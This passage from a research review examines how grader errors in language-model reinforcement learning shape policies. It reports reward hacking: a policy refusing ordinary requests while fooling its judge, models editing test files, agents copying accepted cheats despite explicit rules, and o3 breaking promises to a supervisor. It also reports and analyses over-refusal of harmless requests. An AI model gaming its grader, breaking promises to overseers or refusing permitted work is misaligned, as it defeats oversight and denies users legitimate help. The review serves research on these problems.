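In a later experiment, policies most plainly exploited the judges that scored without reasoning first. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied general requests that have no reference answer, such as writing an essay. They used GPT-OSS-120B as a "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce that judge's scores from 0 to 9. Some of the smaller judges gave a score directly, and others reasoned first.

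The team then trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for up to 1,200 steps. With direct-scoring judges, most policies eventually earned the maximum training reward of 9, while their scores from the gold judge collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a KL penalty did not prevent it either. With the main reasoning judges, the training reward also came close to the maximum, but the scores from the gold judge kept rising.

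Agreement with the gold judge before training did not predict which of these happened:

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge (maximum 100) | Did the gold judge's score keep rising? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct scoring with rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Yes |
| 14B, direct scoring | 87.8 | No |
| 8B, reasoning learned without copying | 86.0 | No |
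| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Yes |

The judge with the highest agreement failed, while the one with the lowest appeared to succeed. But Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from a Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that led the judge to rate the refusals as correct. The gold judge also gave such outputs high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target them.

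The policy's outputs also misled another company's model. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that used GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons, which ranked it above Gemini 2.5. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did worse.

The success of the copied reasoning is therefore doubtful. Judges trained on the gold judge's reasoning probably acquired some of its weaknesses, so a policy that learned to mislead one of them could also mislead the gold judge. The other judges had weaknesses that the gold judge did not share, so it gave the bad outputs low scores. On this reading, the gold judge's score rose only in the runs where it was no longer a good measure of quality. The result with GPT-4.1 suggests that judges from different developers have some weaknesses in common.

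This also affects how far the rubric results can be trusted. In that study, GPT-OSS-120B was the strong training judge, and the share of rejected credits did not grow over about 475 steps. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, policies improved slowly until some point between steps 700 and 1,000, when the gold judge's score began to rise much faster. The two studies differ in step size and tasks, but a policy that has not exploited a strong judge by step 475 may still do so later.

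### Leaky code tests that barely changed the policy

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether missed flaws do similar harm when the grader is an ordinary test suite. Zhang preregistered the main predictions and analyses, then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, with five random seeds for each of two graders. The leaky grader ran each task's original tests, about three on average. The hardened grader instead ran about 105 automatically generated tests per task.

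The leaky tests gave 8.37 points more training reward than the hardened tests. On held-out tasks, which Zhang always scored with the larger kind of suite, the policies trained with hardened tests were only 0.20 points better (90% confidence interval, 0.42 points worse to 0.74 points better). Zhang had decided in advance that a loss of less than 1.5 points was acceptable, and the result was well within that limit.

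The policy also did not learn to exploit the leaky tests more as training went on. Missed flaws made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference small enough to be chance. Two other models of similar size, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, showed no increase either. Zhang then trained those two for 800 steps with three seeds each and again found no increase, although a modest one could have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

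Zhang concludes that training selected wrong programs that the models already tended to write, and did not teach them a new way to cheat. On 9 of 11 tasks with persistent misses, untrained models produced the same characteristic wrong output in at least as large a share of their wrong programs that passed as trained models did. On the task with the most misses, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different, so rewarding one would have done little to make the next more likely.

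Still, in about 12% of the groups of eight attempts where at least one program passed, every program that passed had a flaw the grader missed. In those groups, GRPO raised the probability of wrong programs only.

The extended MBPP tests also reject some correct programs. Zhang confirmed only 47.6% of the 2,821 missed flaws in the Qwen runs as wrong programs, with an interval of 36% to 61%. Some of the 8.37 points was therefore reward the policy deserved, and the experiment compared a lenient grader with a stricter but imperfect one.

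The result is also weaker evidence about longer training than the number of steps suggests. Zhang's counts imply that each 400-step run produced about 6,400 programs, or roughly 26 attempts per task. By comparison, each medical rubric run scored about a million answers. Zhang's policies improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks, so the leaky tests could cancel half or more of the gain and stay within the 1.5-point limit. The upper end of the measured loss, about 0.75 points, is around a quarter to a third of the gain.

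### An audit before training

Zhang also tested whether a developer could find the weak tests before training. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task. A task's leakiness was the share of programs that failed the extra tests, out of those that passed the original ones. If ten programs passed the original tests and four of those failed the extra ones, the leakiness was 0.4.

This score predicted where the training reward would be wrong. Its rank correlation with the share of missed flaws among rewarded programs was 0.80 for Qwen, 0.81 for DeepSeek-Coder and 0.70 for Llama. Controlling for task difficulty hardly changed the Qwen figure. On the 77 tasks the audit flagged, 45.9% of Qwen's rewarded programs were missed flaws, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Half of all missed flaws came from 18 tasks.

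Such a strong correlation is less surprising when the policy changes so little, because the audit and the training run then test nearly the same programs. A policy that learned to write something new could exploit tests that looked sound in the audit. The audit's small samples also missed some existing flaws. Programs written during training exposed flaws in the tests for 74 tasks that the audit had rated clean. The audit also works only if the developer already has a better test suite to compare against, and that suite could itself serve as the reward.

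Leakiness did not reliably predict where training would do harm. On held-out tasks with leaky tests, the Qwen policies trained on hardened tests did 1.6 points better than those trained on the original tests, while the DeepSeek-Coder policies trained on hardened tests did 1.4 points worse. Zhang treats this comparison as exploratory because it was not part of the original plan.

### Why only some policies exploited their graders

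These results agree that the training reward can overstate a policy's progress, but they disagree about whether the policy gets worse.

| Grader | Policy | Length in steps | Training reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with medical rubrics | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 475 | Rose sharply | Rose slightly, then levelled off |
| GPT-OSS-120B with medical rubrics | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | About 475 | Rose | Rose on the rubrics, fell on overall quality |
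| Rule-based checker and tuned judge | Qwen2.5-7B | Over 450 | Surged after about 450 | Fell steeply |
| Direct-scoring judges | Three models, 4B to 8B | Up to 1,200 | Near the maximum | Collapsed |
| Judges with copied reasoning | Three models, 4B to 8B | Up to 1,200 | Near the maximum | Rose, but the gold judge was misled |
| Original MBPP tests | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct | 400 | 8.37 points above hardened tests | 0.20 points below hardened tests |

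The results most likely differ because some exploitable misses work on far more tasks than others. An empty opener can pass on almost any question, so every reward for it makes the same behaviour more likely everywhere. A wrong program that passes three weak tests usually passes only on that task. Zhang's policies were trained on each task only a few times, and the wrong programs varied, so training had little to reinforce. The rubric misses fall between these two. No single phrase satisfies every rubric, but writing longer answers that touch on more topics helps with most of them.

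This also fits the planted errors, where keywords that worked on every problem often spread quickly. It does not explain why Qwen2.5-7B exploited the tuned mathematics judge but not the untuned one, since both judges passed empty symbols on many problems. Chance may have played a part, if only one of the policies happened to produce such an output.

The main alternative explanation is the amount of training. The mathematics policy took about 450 steps to exploit its judge, and the policies trained with reasoning judges took longer. Zhang's 800-step runs are weaker evidence against this explanation than their length suggests, because each produced only about 12,800 programs. If policies need hundreds of thousands of attempts to find an exploit and learn to use it regularly, Zhang's experiment was too small to show this.

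Policy size could matter as well. Zhang's models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, while the policies that exploited AI judges had 4 billion or more. In the rubric experiments, rejected credits rose by nearly the same amount at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but those experiments do not show whether a much smaller policy would have found the same misses.

The kind of grader changed along with all of these. A language model that reads an answer can respond to its wording, whereas a test suite responds only to what the program does when it runs. But a policy can also learn to exploit a grader written in code, as it did when Egashira and colleagues planted a keyword error in a simple answer checker. The advantage of Zhang's test suite may therefore have come from gaps that differed from task to task, and a suite with the same gap on every task could fail as badly as a judge.

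The studies also measure the true reward differently. Zhang ran programs against more tests, while the others relied on AI judges that can make the same mistakes as the training judge. Harm can therefore go unnoticed, as it did at first when a policy's outputs misled both its training judge and GPT-OSS-120B. A sharp fall in an independent judge's score is more convincing than a rise, because training does not reward the policy for producing outputs that only the independent judge scores poorly.

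None of these experiments separates the possible causes. An experiment that did so would train the same policy twice on the same coding tasks, once against a leaky test suite and once against an AI judge, with equal numbers of attempts. It would also need to match the graders' initial miss rates and vary whether the same flaw passes on one task or on many.

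## Whether rewarded cheating spreads beyond the graded task

A model that earns reward by cheating on a coding test might learn only that trick, or it might learn to cheat wherever it can, or to aim for whatever the grader will pass. All three earn the same reward on the training tasks, so nobody can tell from the grader's scores which one the model learned. They lead to different behavior on other tasks, where the damage from one loophole could far exceed the accuracy lost on the task that contained it.

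A false alarm rejects sound work, so it cannot directly reward cheating. If rewarded cheating spreads beyond the graded task, developers have a reason to give missed flaws more weight than false alarms, whereas Youden's J gives both equal weight.

### From one exploit to wider misconduct

In the most limited form of spread, a model trained on some exploits also uses others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own faulty checker. The easiest exploits only require a certain string in a comment. In a harder one, the submitted program can change the test inputs to cases for which it has the answers. After fine-tuning, models in OpenAI's gpt-oss family hacked significantly more often on kinds of exploit held out of the training data, whether or not the prompt asked them to hack. The problem descriptions contained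 hints, so the models did not have to find the weaknesses unaided.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, reported a much wider spread. The researchers gave models information about possible hacks, either in the prompt or through training on synthetic documents, and then trained them on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments. Models that discovered hacks went on to misbehave in evaluations unrelated to those tasks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody trained the models to misbehave there. The UK AI Security Institute's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduces both versions of the experiment and reports some of the same effect.

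Two interventions reduced the spread in Anthropic's experiments. One penalised every hack using an error-free monitor, which developers rarely have. The other, inoculation prompting, still rewarded hacks but added an instruction during training that presented hacking as acceptable.

The success of inoculation prompting suggests that the meaning of a hack matters, because the instruction changed that meaning but not what the grader rewarded. But the model may instead have learned to limit the bad behaviour to prompts containing the instruction. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the method a partial remedy, citing work by Dubiński and colleagues in which common interventions left misalignment that appeared only when the prompt contained particular triggers.

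### Siding with the grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied the most general of the three lessons. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' wishes act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers made the rewards and the developers' wishes conflict.

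They trained two copies of each model on roughly 9,200 synthetic documents per copy, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The measure is:

gap = share of programs with comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when users prefer them

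A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents had to describe both preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's might infer that users wanted the same thing.

The researchers applied this method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that did not include safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late stages, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps between pairs that excluded the grader changed much less, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to documents in general. The gap clearly grew on two of the four main evaluations, but results were mixed on the other two.

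Another experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task.

| Stage of training | Promises broken when the grader wants the task finished and leadership wants honesty | Promises broken when these preferences are swapped | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
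| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The early model had broken its promise much more often before it read either set of documents. The table therefore shows growing sensitivity to the grader, not growing dishonesty. The late model's 87% was close to its rate without documents, which would make sense if it already assumed that graders reward finished tasks.

The o3 results provide little evidence about the effect of missed flaws in particular. A model earns more reward by attending to the grader even when the grader is always right, so training against an error-free grader might produce the same trend.

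A second, more relevant comparison used two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, the gap for comprehensions, averaged over the three opposing parties, was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to edit tests. For Kimi, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. The synthetic documents concerned coding style and never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned more than how to edit test files.

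Højmark and colleagues compared the hacking models with the originals, but had no control models that received the same training with test files they could not edit. The o3 results suggest that such models might also have shifted towards the grader, so an unknown part of the rise from 33 to 86 may come from reinforcement learning itself.

The trend in o3 also comes from a single training run, and the one attempt to replicate it in another model failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a short project from a training course, and its null result is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model may only mean that the documents did not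 have their intended effect.

### Why varied training could favour a general strategy

Apollo Research's framework for measuring training pressures predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, which is one reason to expect reward-seeking to grow. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a simpler mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough.

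Suppose a trick that works in only one environment starts with odds of 1 to 100 against honest work, while a general strategy of working out what the grader wants starts with odds of 1 to a million. Each round of training in that environment doubles the odds of both, so after 20 rounds the trick is still 10,000 times as common as the general strategy. If the developer instead spreads the 20 rounds evenly over four environments, each with its own trick, the odds of each trick double only five times. The odds of the general strategy double 20 times, which makes it about three times as common as any one trick. This example assumes that the general strategy carries over perfectly between environments, but in real models it will carry over only in part.

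This complicates the lesson from Zhang's experiment with leaky tests, where the variety of gaps protected the developer because each gap worked on very few tasks. A more capable policy could learn to find out what the tests leave unchecked and use that one strategy on all of the tasks, so variety would no longer protect the developer. Zhang's models may have been too small to learn this strategy.

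### Copying a cheat that the grader accepted

A missed flaw can also spread without training if other agents see that the grader accepted it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test.

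When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

The models' weights stayed fixed, so these agents were imitating what they read and had not learned anything lasting. The cheating did carry over to a second problem in the same conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The rate fell to 39% when a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes.

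Rejecting cheats only partly limited their spread. When Vaid changed only the label on a cheat, most agents still copied the version labeled "rejected". In another experiment, an AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. That is well below 94%, but about five times the rate for agents working alone. The reviewer's near-perfect flaw recall did not stop the spread, because the rejected code stayed where other agents could read it.

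Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission. One finding strongly supports this. Among agents working alone that had seen no example of a cheat, 30 of 68 cheated after reading a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 agents given an empty record and no such sentence. Permission cannot fully explain the cheating, since agents also copied rejected cheats. The record also showed them code that passed the faulty test, which no correct program could pass.

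That faulty test both rejects correct code, a false alarm, and passes code written to fool it, a missed flaw. Of the agents who saw the honest code of six teammates fail, 14% cheated, compared with none of the agents who saw an empty record. False alarms can therefore prompt cheating when honest work has no way to pass, even though they don't reward it.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate cheats

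All of this evidence comes from cases unlike an ordinary grading error. MacDiarmid and colleagues told their models about hacks before rewarding them, Redwood's models edited the files meant to test them, and Vaid's agents broke an explicit rule. The flaws that test suites and rubric judges usually miss are bugs and partly met criteria, which a model can produce while trying to do the task.

The difference could matter because training can strengthen traits that merely accompany rewarded outputs, as in the arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, they also kept the reward rule the same and varied how common a trait was at the start and how closely it was associated with good answers. The trait became more common when it accompanied good answers and rarer when it accompanied bad ones. Similarly, a program that edits its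 own tests may come with reasoning about how to fool the grader, so rewarding it could strengthen a habit of deception. A program with an honest bug comes with reasoning about the problem, so rewarding it could instead strengthen a habit of trying to solve the problem.

Zhang draws the same distinction, writing that natural test-suite errors "lack the cheating semantics" behind the wider misalignment, but did not test whether lacking them protects a model. The distinction is plausible and fits the results with inoculation prompting, but it may not hold for long, because a policy can begin with honest mistakes that happen to pass and later learn to produce them on purpose. One policy learned to submit only the word "Solution" to an AI judge, which is already hard to describe as an attempt at the problem.

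Researchers could test the distinction by training copies of one capable model on the same coding tasks with different graders. One grader would pass wrong programs that read as honest attempts, and another would pass programs that edit the tests. To separate the effect of editing the tests from the effect of breaking a rule, some copies trained against the second grader would get instructions that allow the edits, and others would get instructions that forbid them. Further copies would train against an error-free grader as a control, which the comparison of Redwood's models lacked. The researchers would also have to keep the number of rewarded flaws equal, because a model might learn to exploit editable tests much faster than it happens to write wrong programs that pass.

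After training, researchers would measure each copy's gap in favour of the grader and its conduct on unrelated tasks. If only forbidden test-editing led to wider misbehaviour, a grader's miss rate would be a poor measure of this risk, and developers should focus on closing loopholes that a model would recognise as cheating to exploit. If honest-looking mistakes had the same effect, every missed flaw would do harm beyond the accuracy lost on its own task. Adding a grader that often rejects sound work would show whether false alarms also teach a model to put the grader first.

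## What false alarms teach a model and what they cost

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the policy can do instead. If a checker rejects one way of writing a fraction, the policy can learn to write it another way, so the false alarm only delays training. If the checker rejects every correct answer to some class of questions, the policy has nothing to switch to and learns nothing from those questions. If a safety grader flags harmless answers, the policy can avoid the flags by refusing to answer, which can leave it less useful than before training.

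### Correct answers that a maths checker rejected

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) audited Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based maths checker. The researchers had a small DeepSeek model answer each of about 250,000 problems four times, then collected the 226,000 answers that followed the required format but that Prime Verifier rejected. Two language models regraded these answers and agreed that 38.5% were correct. The researchers read 200 of those by hand and disagreed with the models on only one.

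The 38.5% is a share of rejections, not a false-alarm rate, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all responses. The audit omits most of the model's answers, which numbered about a million, because they either passed or broke the format. If nearly all of the omitted answers were correct and passed, the false-alarm rate was about 10%.

The most common cause of false alarms was ordinary language in the answer or the key. Formatting, such as a missing space, came next, followed by notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

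### When the only correct answer fails

Suppose one of eight attempts at a hard problem is correct. GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong attempt −0.38. If the checker rejects the correct attempt, all eight score zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. On an easier problem, other correct attempts usually pass. The table gives the share of eight-attempt groups that still have mixed verdicts, assuming that the checker passes no wrong answers:

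| Correct answers rejected | Problem solved 5% of the time | Problem solved 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 99% |
| 50% | 18% | 90% |
| 90% | 4% | 34% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

Xu and colleagues saw this loss when they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 5,000 hard problems with Prime Verifier and had language models regrade every attempt. Early in training, Prime Verifier rejected every attempt on 50% of the problems, but the language models rejected every attempt on only 35%. Three in ten of the problems with no accepted attempt therefore had a correct one that the policy could have learned from.

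False alarms affected about 20% of attempts on average and stayed common throughout training. The policy may have been unable to avoid many of them, because a checker that cannot parse its own answer key will reject the right answer however the policy writes it. Xu and colleagues also report that the share of problems with at least one false alarm rose to about half, and suggest that the policy was exploring new answer formats. But that share is cumulative, so it could not have fallen.

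### What rechecking the rejections gained

To recover the lost answers, the team fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TinyV, to re-examine only the answers that Prime Verifier rejected. This added 6% to the cost of training and raised average scores by 2.6 and 2.8 points:

| Change in score, in points | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | +10.0 | +6.4 |
| MATH | +1.0 | +1.0 |
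| AMC | −1.2 | +4.8 |
| Olympiad Bench | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| Average | +2.6 | +2.8 |

Most of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions chosen because their answers are hard to check. Scores on the other three benchmarks may understate the improvement, because Prime Verifier graded them and could still reject correct answers in unusual forms. The training problems had already produced false alarms, so the gain on ordinary maths data would probably be smaller.

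Developers often avoid false alarms by training only on problems with simple answers. In this experiment, that choice lowered the model's score more than the false alarms did. Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.0 on HardVerify-Math after training on easily checked problems, 58.6 after training on hard-to-check problems with Prime Verifier alone, and 68.7 with TinyV added. The comparison somewhat favours training on the hard-to-check problems, because half of HardVerify-Math came from the same collection as those problems.

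Rechecking can also make a grader miss more flaws. Huang and colleagues used the same two-stage design, and their policy began to exploit the second judge after about 450 steps. Xu and colleagues' reported settings imply a training run of about 470 steps, which is too short to rule out later exploitation. However, TinyV gives its verdict without written reasoning, as did the judge that resisted exploitation in the earlier study.

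### False alarms that depend on the language

A checker can have a low false-alarm rate in one language and a high one in another. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, gave three models the same 80 school maths problems in English, Japanese and Chinese, with eight attempts at each. They compared an exact-match checker with one that recognises equivalent ways of writing a number. The exact-match checker passed no wrong answers, but it rejected many correct ones:

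| Correct answers rejected | English | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 14.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.2% | 64.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 34.2% | 9.0% | 8.4% |

The worst language differed between models because each model formatted its answers differently. Qwen3-8B often put its Japanese answers in angle brackets, writing "<18>" for 18, which accounted for 307 of its 308 false alarms in Japanese. The model solved 75% of the Japanese attempts, but the checker passed only about 27%. In English, the model solved 95% and the checker passed about 83%. A developer who looked only at the rewards would have greatly underestimated the model's performance in Japanese.

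Zhou and colleagues predict that training against this checker would suppress correct Japanese reasoning. Training seems more likely to delay it, at least for this model, because more than a third of the model's correct Japanese answers already passed and the policy could learn to drop the brackets. The risk of suppression is greater if a developer mixes languages within a comparison group. Rejected Japanese answers would then be compared with accepted English ones, and the update would lower the probability of correct Japanese answers.

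The paper's own training experiments are too small to settle this. In one run on a single language, all attempts within each group got the same reward at all five logged steps, so the model learned nothing. The paper attributes the identical rewards to the false alarms, but rewards are also identical when every attempt passes.

In another run, accuracy on 68 test answers rose from 64.7% to 73.5%, while the gap in grading errors between languages grew from 41.7 to 50 points. The gap is based on errors as a share of all answers, so it can grow just because the model gives more correct answers for the checker to reject. If all the false alarms were in Japanese, the checker would have rejected 10 of 18 correct answers before training and 12 of 21 afterwards, almost the same rate. Training did not remove the bias, but there is little sign that it made the checker harsher.

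Asking for a bare number in the prompt reduced the gap between languages in Qwen3-8B's false-alarm rate to less than two points on a separate set of 20 problems. Fine-tuning the model on the answer format removed the gap entirely. The model still solved fewer problems in Japanese than in English, and changing the checker could not fix that.

### Refusing as a way to avoid false alarms

A policy loses nothing of value by dropping angle brackets, but training against an over-sensitive safety grader may teach it to decline harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

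Suppose a policy answers a harmless request in four of eight attempts and refuses in the other four. The grader scores only safety, so it passes every refusal, but it mistakenly flags one answer. The flagged answer gets an advantage of −2.65, and the other seven attempts get 0.38 each. The four answers therefore average −0.38 and the four refusals 0.38, so the update favours refusing. Over many updates, any false-alarm rate above zero has this effect if refusals always pass. Flags become rarer as refusals spread, so a developer who counted only flags would see an improvement.

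The grader here wrongly flags a harmless answer and wrongly passes a useless refusal. Correcting the second error removes the incentive to refuse. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) reward safe answers on harmful prompts and helpful answers on harmless ones. They mix the two kinds of prompt to keep the policy from learning to refuse everything.

They also reward the model's reasoning separately from its final answer. On harmful prompts, the reasoning is rewarded more for exploring a harmful reading, while the answer is rewarded more for being safe. The aim is to teach the model to work out what an ambiguous request means before deciding whether to refuse. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model had a better balance of safety and refusals than other open models of its size. When they applied the same combined reward to the whole output instead, the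 reasoning became increasingly harmful even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful.

### How often current systems refuse harmless requests

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) measured refusals by six commercial models in August 2026, counting a refusal only when two judges agreed. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of prompts on XSTest, a 2023 set of safe prompts that look dangerous, and 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject, a harder set from 2025. A low refusal rate on XSTest is therefore weak evidence of how a current model handles difficult cases. Neither range shows how often the models refuse in ordinary use, because the designers chose prompts likely to provoke refusals.

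Many refusals come from a separate filter, not the model. On OR-Bench-Hard, another set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, a filter on incoming requests blocked 17.4% of prompts to Claude Opus 5, while the model itself refused 6.2%. Retraining the model to refuse less would therefore not have removed most of these refusals. A filter's false alarms inconvenience users, but they affect what the model learns only if developers also use the filter's verdicts in training.

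Anthropic accepted a very high false-alarm rate when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions for fear that the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. Blocked questions went to a less capable model. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

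In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should flag, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained the classifier on new data. Biology questions then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests and research with dangerous uses, but it gives no miss rates, so we don't know whether the retrained classifier misses more of them than before.

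A filter's refusal rate can be much lower when measured across all of a company's traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, refused 0.38% of production traffic. That rate and the amount of computing it required limited its use. The new system refuses 0.05%. It includes a first classifier that needs little computing and sends suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that the first classifier can be allowed more false alarms because each one leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

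A new model can also be more cautious than its predecessor. When Anthropic tested cybersecurity requests to its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

### Over-refusal without grading errors

A high refusal rate does not prove that the safety grader raised false alarms. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models trained on correct safety labels may still refuse harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces this to the effect of each update on similar prompts, since training a model to refuse a toxic prompt also makes it more likely to refuse prompts that merely look toxic. The researchers found that this link stayed strong throughout safety training. Even for normal prompts, the probability of refusal reached about 10% in the early and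 middle phases.

The choice of harmless examples can limit this spread. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) finds that models refuse harmless requests more often when they are close in meaning to phrases associated with refusal. Adding harmless training examples that resemble those phrases substantially reduced over-refusal and kept defences against jailbreaks strong. These examples lie near the boundary between what the model refuses and what it answers, whereas generic harmless examples may be too far from it to help.

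That result rests mainly on a keyword search for refusals, which can miss an answer that politely withholds the requested information. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how the wording of safety-training responses affects false refusals, used a broader definition of refusal. Its human evaluators counted an answer as a refusal if it gave only surface-level advice or concentrated on risks without addressing the request. Under a keyword search, a training method could appear to succeed when it had only changed how the model declines.

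### Are false alarms always the safer error?

Some evidence supports the advice to avoid misses even if that means more false alarms. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, planted misses could destroy a model's accuracy, while planted false alarms mostly delayed training. But other evidence shows that false alarms do more damage under several conditions.

When errors are random, neither false alarms nor misses are always worse. At error rates of 50%, false alarms harmed OLMo3-7B more than misses did, while misses were slightly more harmful for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Either result is plausible, because both models went from solving few of their problems to solving most of them, and which error is more harmful changes along the way.

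Exact-match checkers pass almost no wrong answers, so nearly all of their harm comes from false alarms. If such a checker rejects the only form in which a policy ever gives the right answer, the problem contributes nothing to training. Egashira and colleagues make the same point about a grader that rejects everything in one subject, where training cannot raise accuracy above a plateau. The equation for random errors seems to imply that false alarms matter least on hard problems, where sound outputs are scarce, but it assumes that false alarms and missed flaws are equally common and occur at random, so it does not describe these checkers.

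False alarms can also do more harm than missed flaws when the policy cannot exploit the misses. For example, replacing the leaky code tests that Zhang studied with stricter ones barely improved the policy. In such a case, added false alarms could easily outweigh the benefit of catching more flaws, especially if the new tests reject every correct solution to some tasks.

Some training methods depend on accurate rejections. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats rejected outputs as reliable examples of what to avoid and passed outputs as unconfirmed. The method suits a grader that rarely rejects sound work, even if it misses most flaws. When a language model checked its own answers to olympiad problems, nearly all of its rejections were right, but it caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong answers. Prime Verifier would be a poor choice for this method,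 since more than a third of the answers rejected in the TinyV audit were correct.

Over-refusal is the clearest exception to the advice, because training can leave the model worse than it started. A developer may still accept many false alarms when a harmful answer could be catastrophic, as Anthropic did with biology. That decision depends on how much each kind of error harms people rather than how it affects learning.

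The two errors can also interact. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues combined the rule that rejected answers in English with the loophole that passed any answer containing "Certainly". When the rejection took priority, the false alarm closed the loophole for Qwen, which switched to Chinese, stopped using the English word, and was only delayed. Under the same combination, the loophole stayed open for OLMo, which had previously got around the language rule with repeated English words, and the model collapsed completely.

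## How large a penalty must be when some flaws go undetected

A developer whose monitor misses some cheating may try to compensate with a heavier penalty for the cheating it catches. Simple arithmetic gives the smallest penalty that should remove the incentive to cheat. That minimum can be far too low in practice, because a policy may move towards the kinds of cheating that the monitor misses. Some penalties have no effect even with a perfect monitor, because GRPO cancels them.

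### Why a lower score for failure can change nothing

Suppose a grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the developer lowers the score for a failure to −100. Under GRPO this changes nothing, because normalising by the group's mean and standard deviation leaves only the share of passes to affect the advantages. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives the advantages for a group in which a share x of the outputs pass:

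advantage of a pass = √((1 − x)/x)

advantage of a failure = −√(x/(1 − x))

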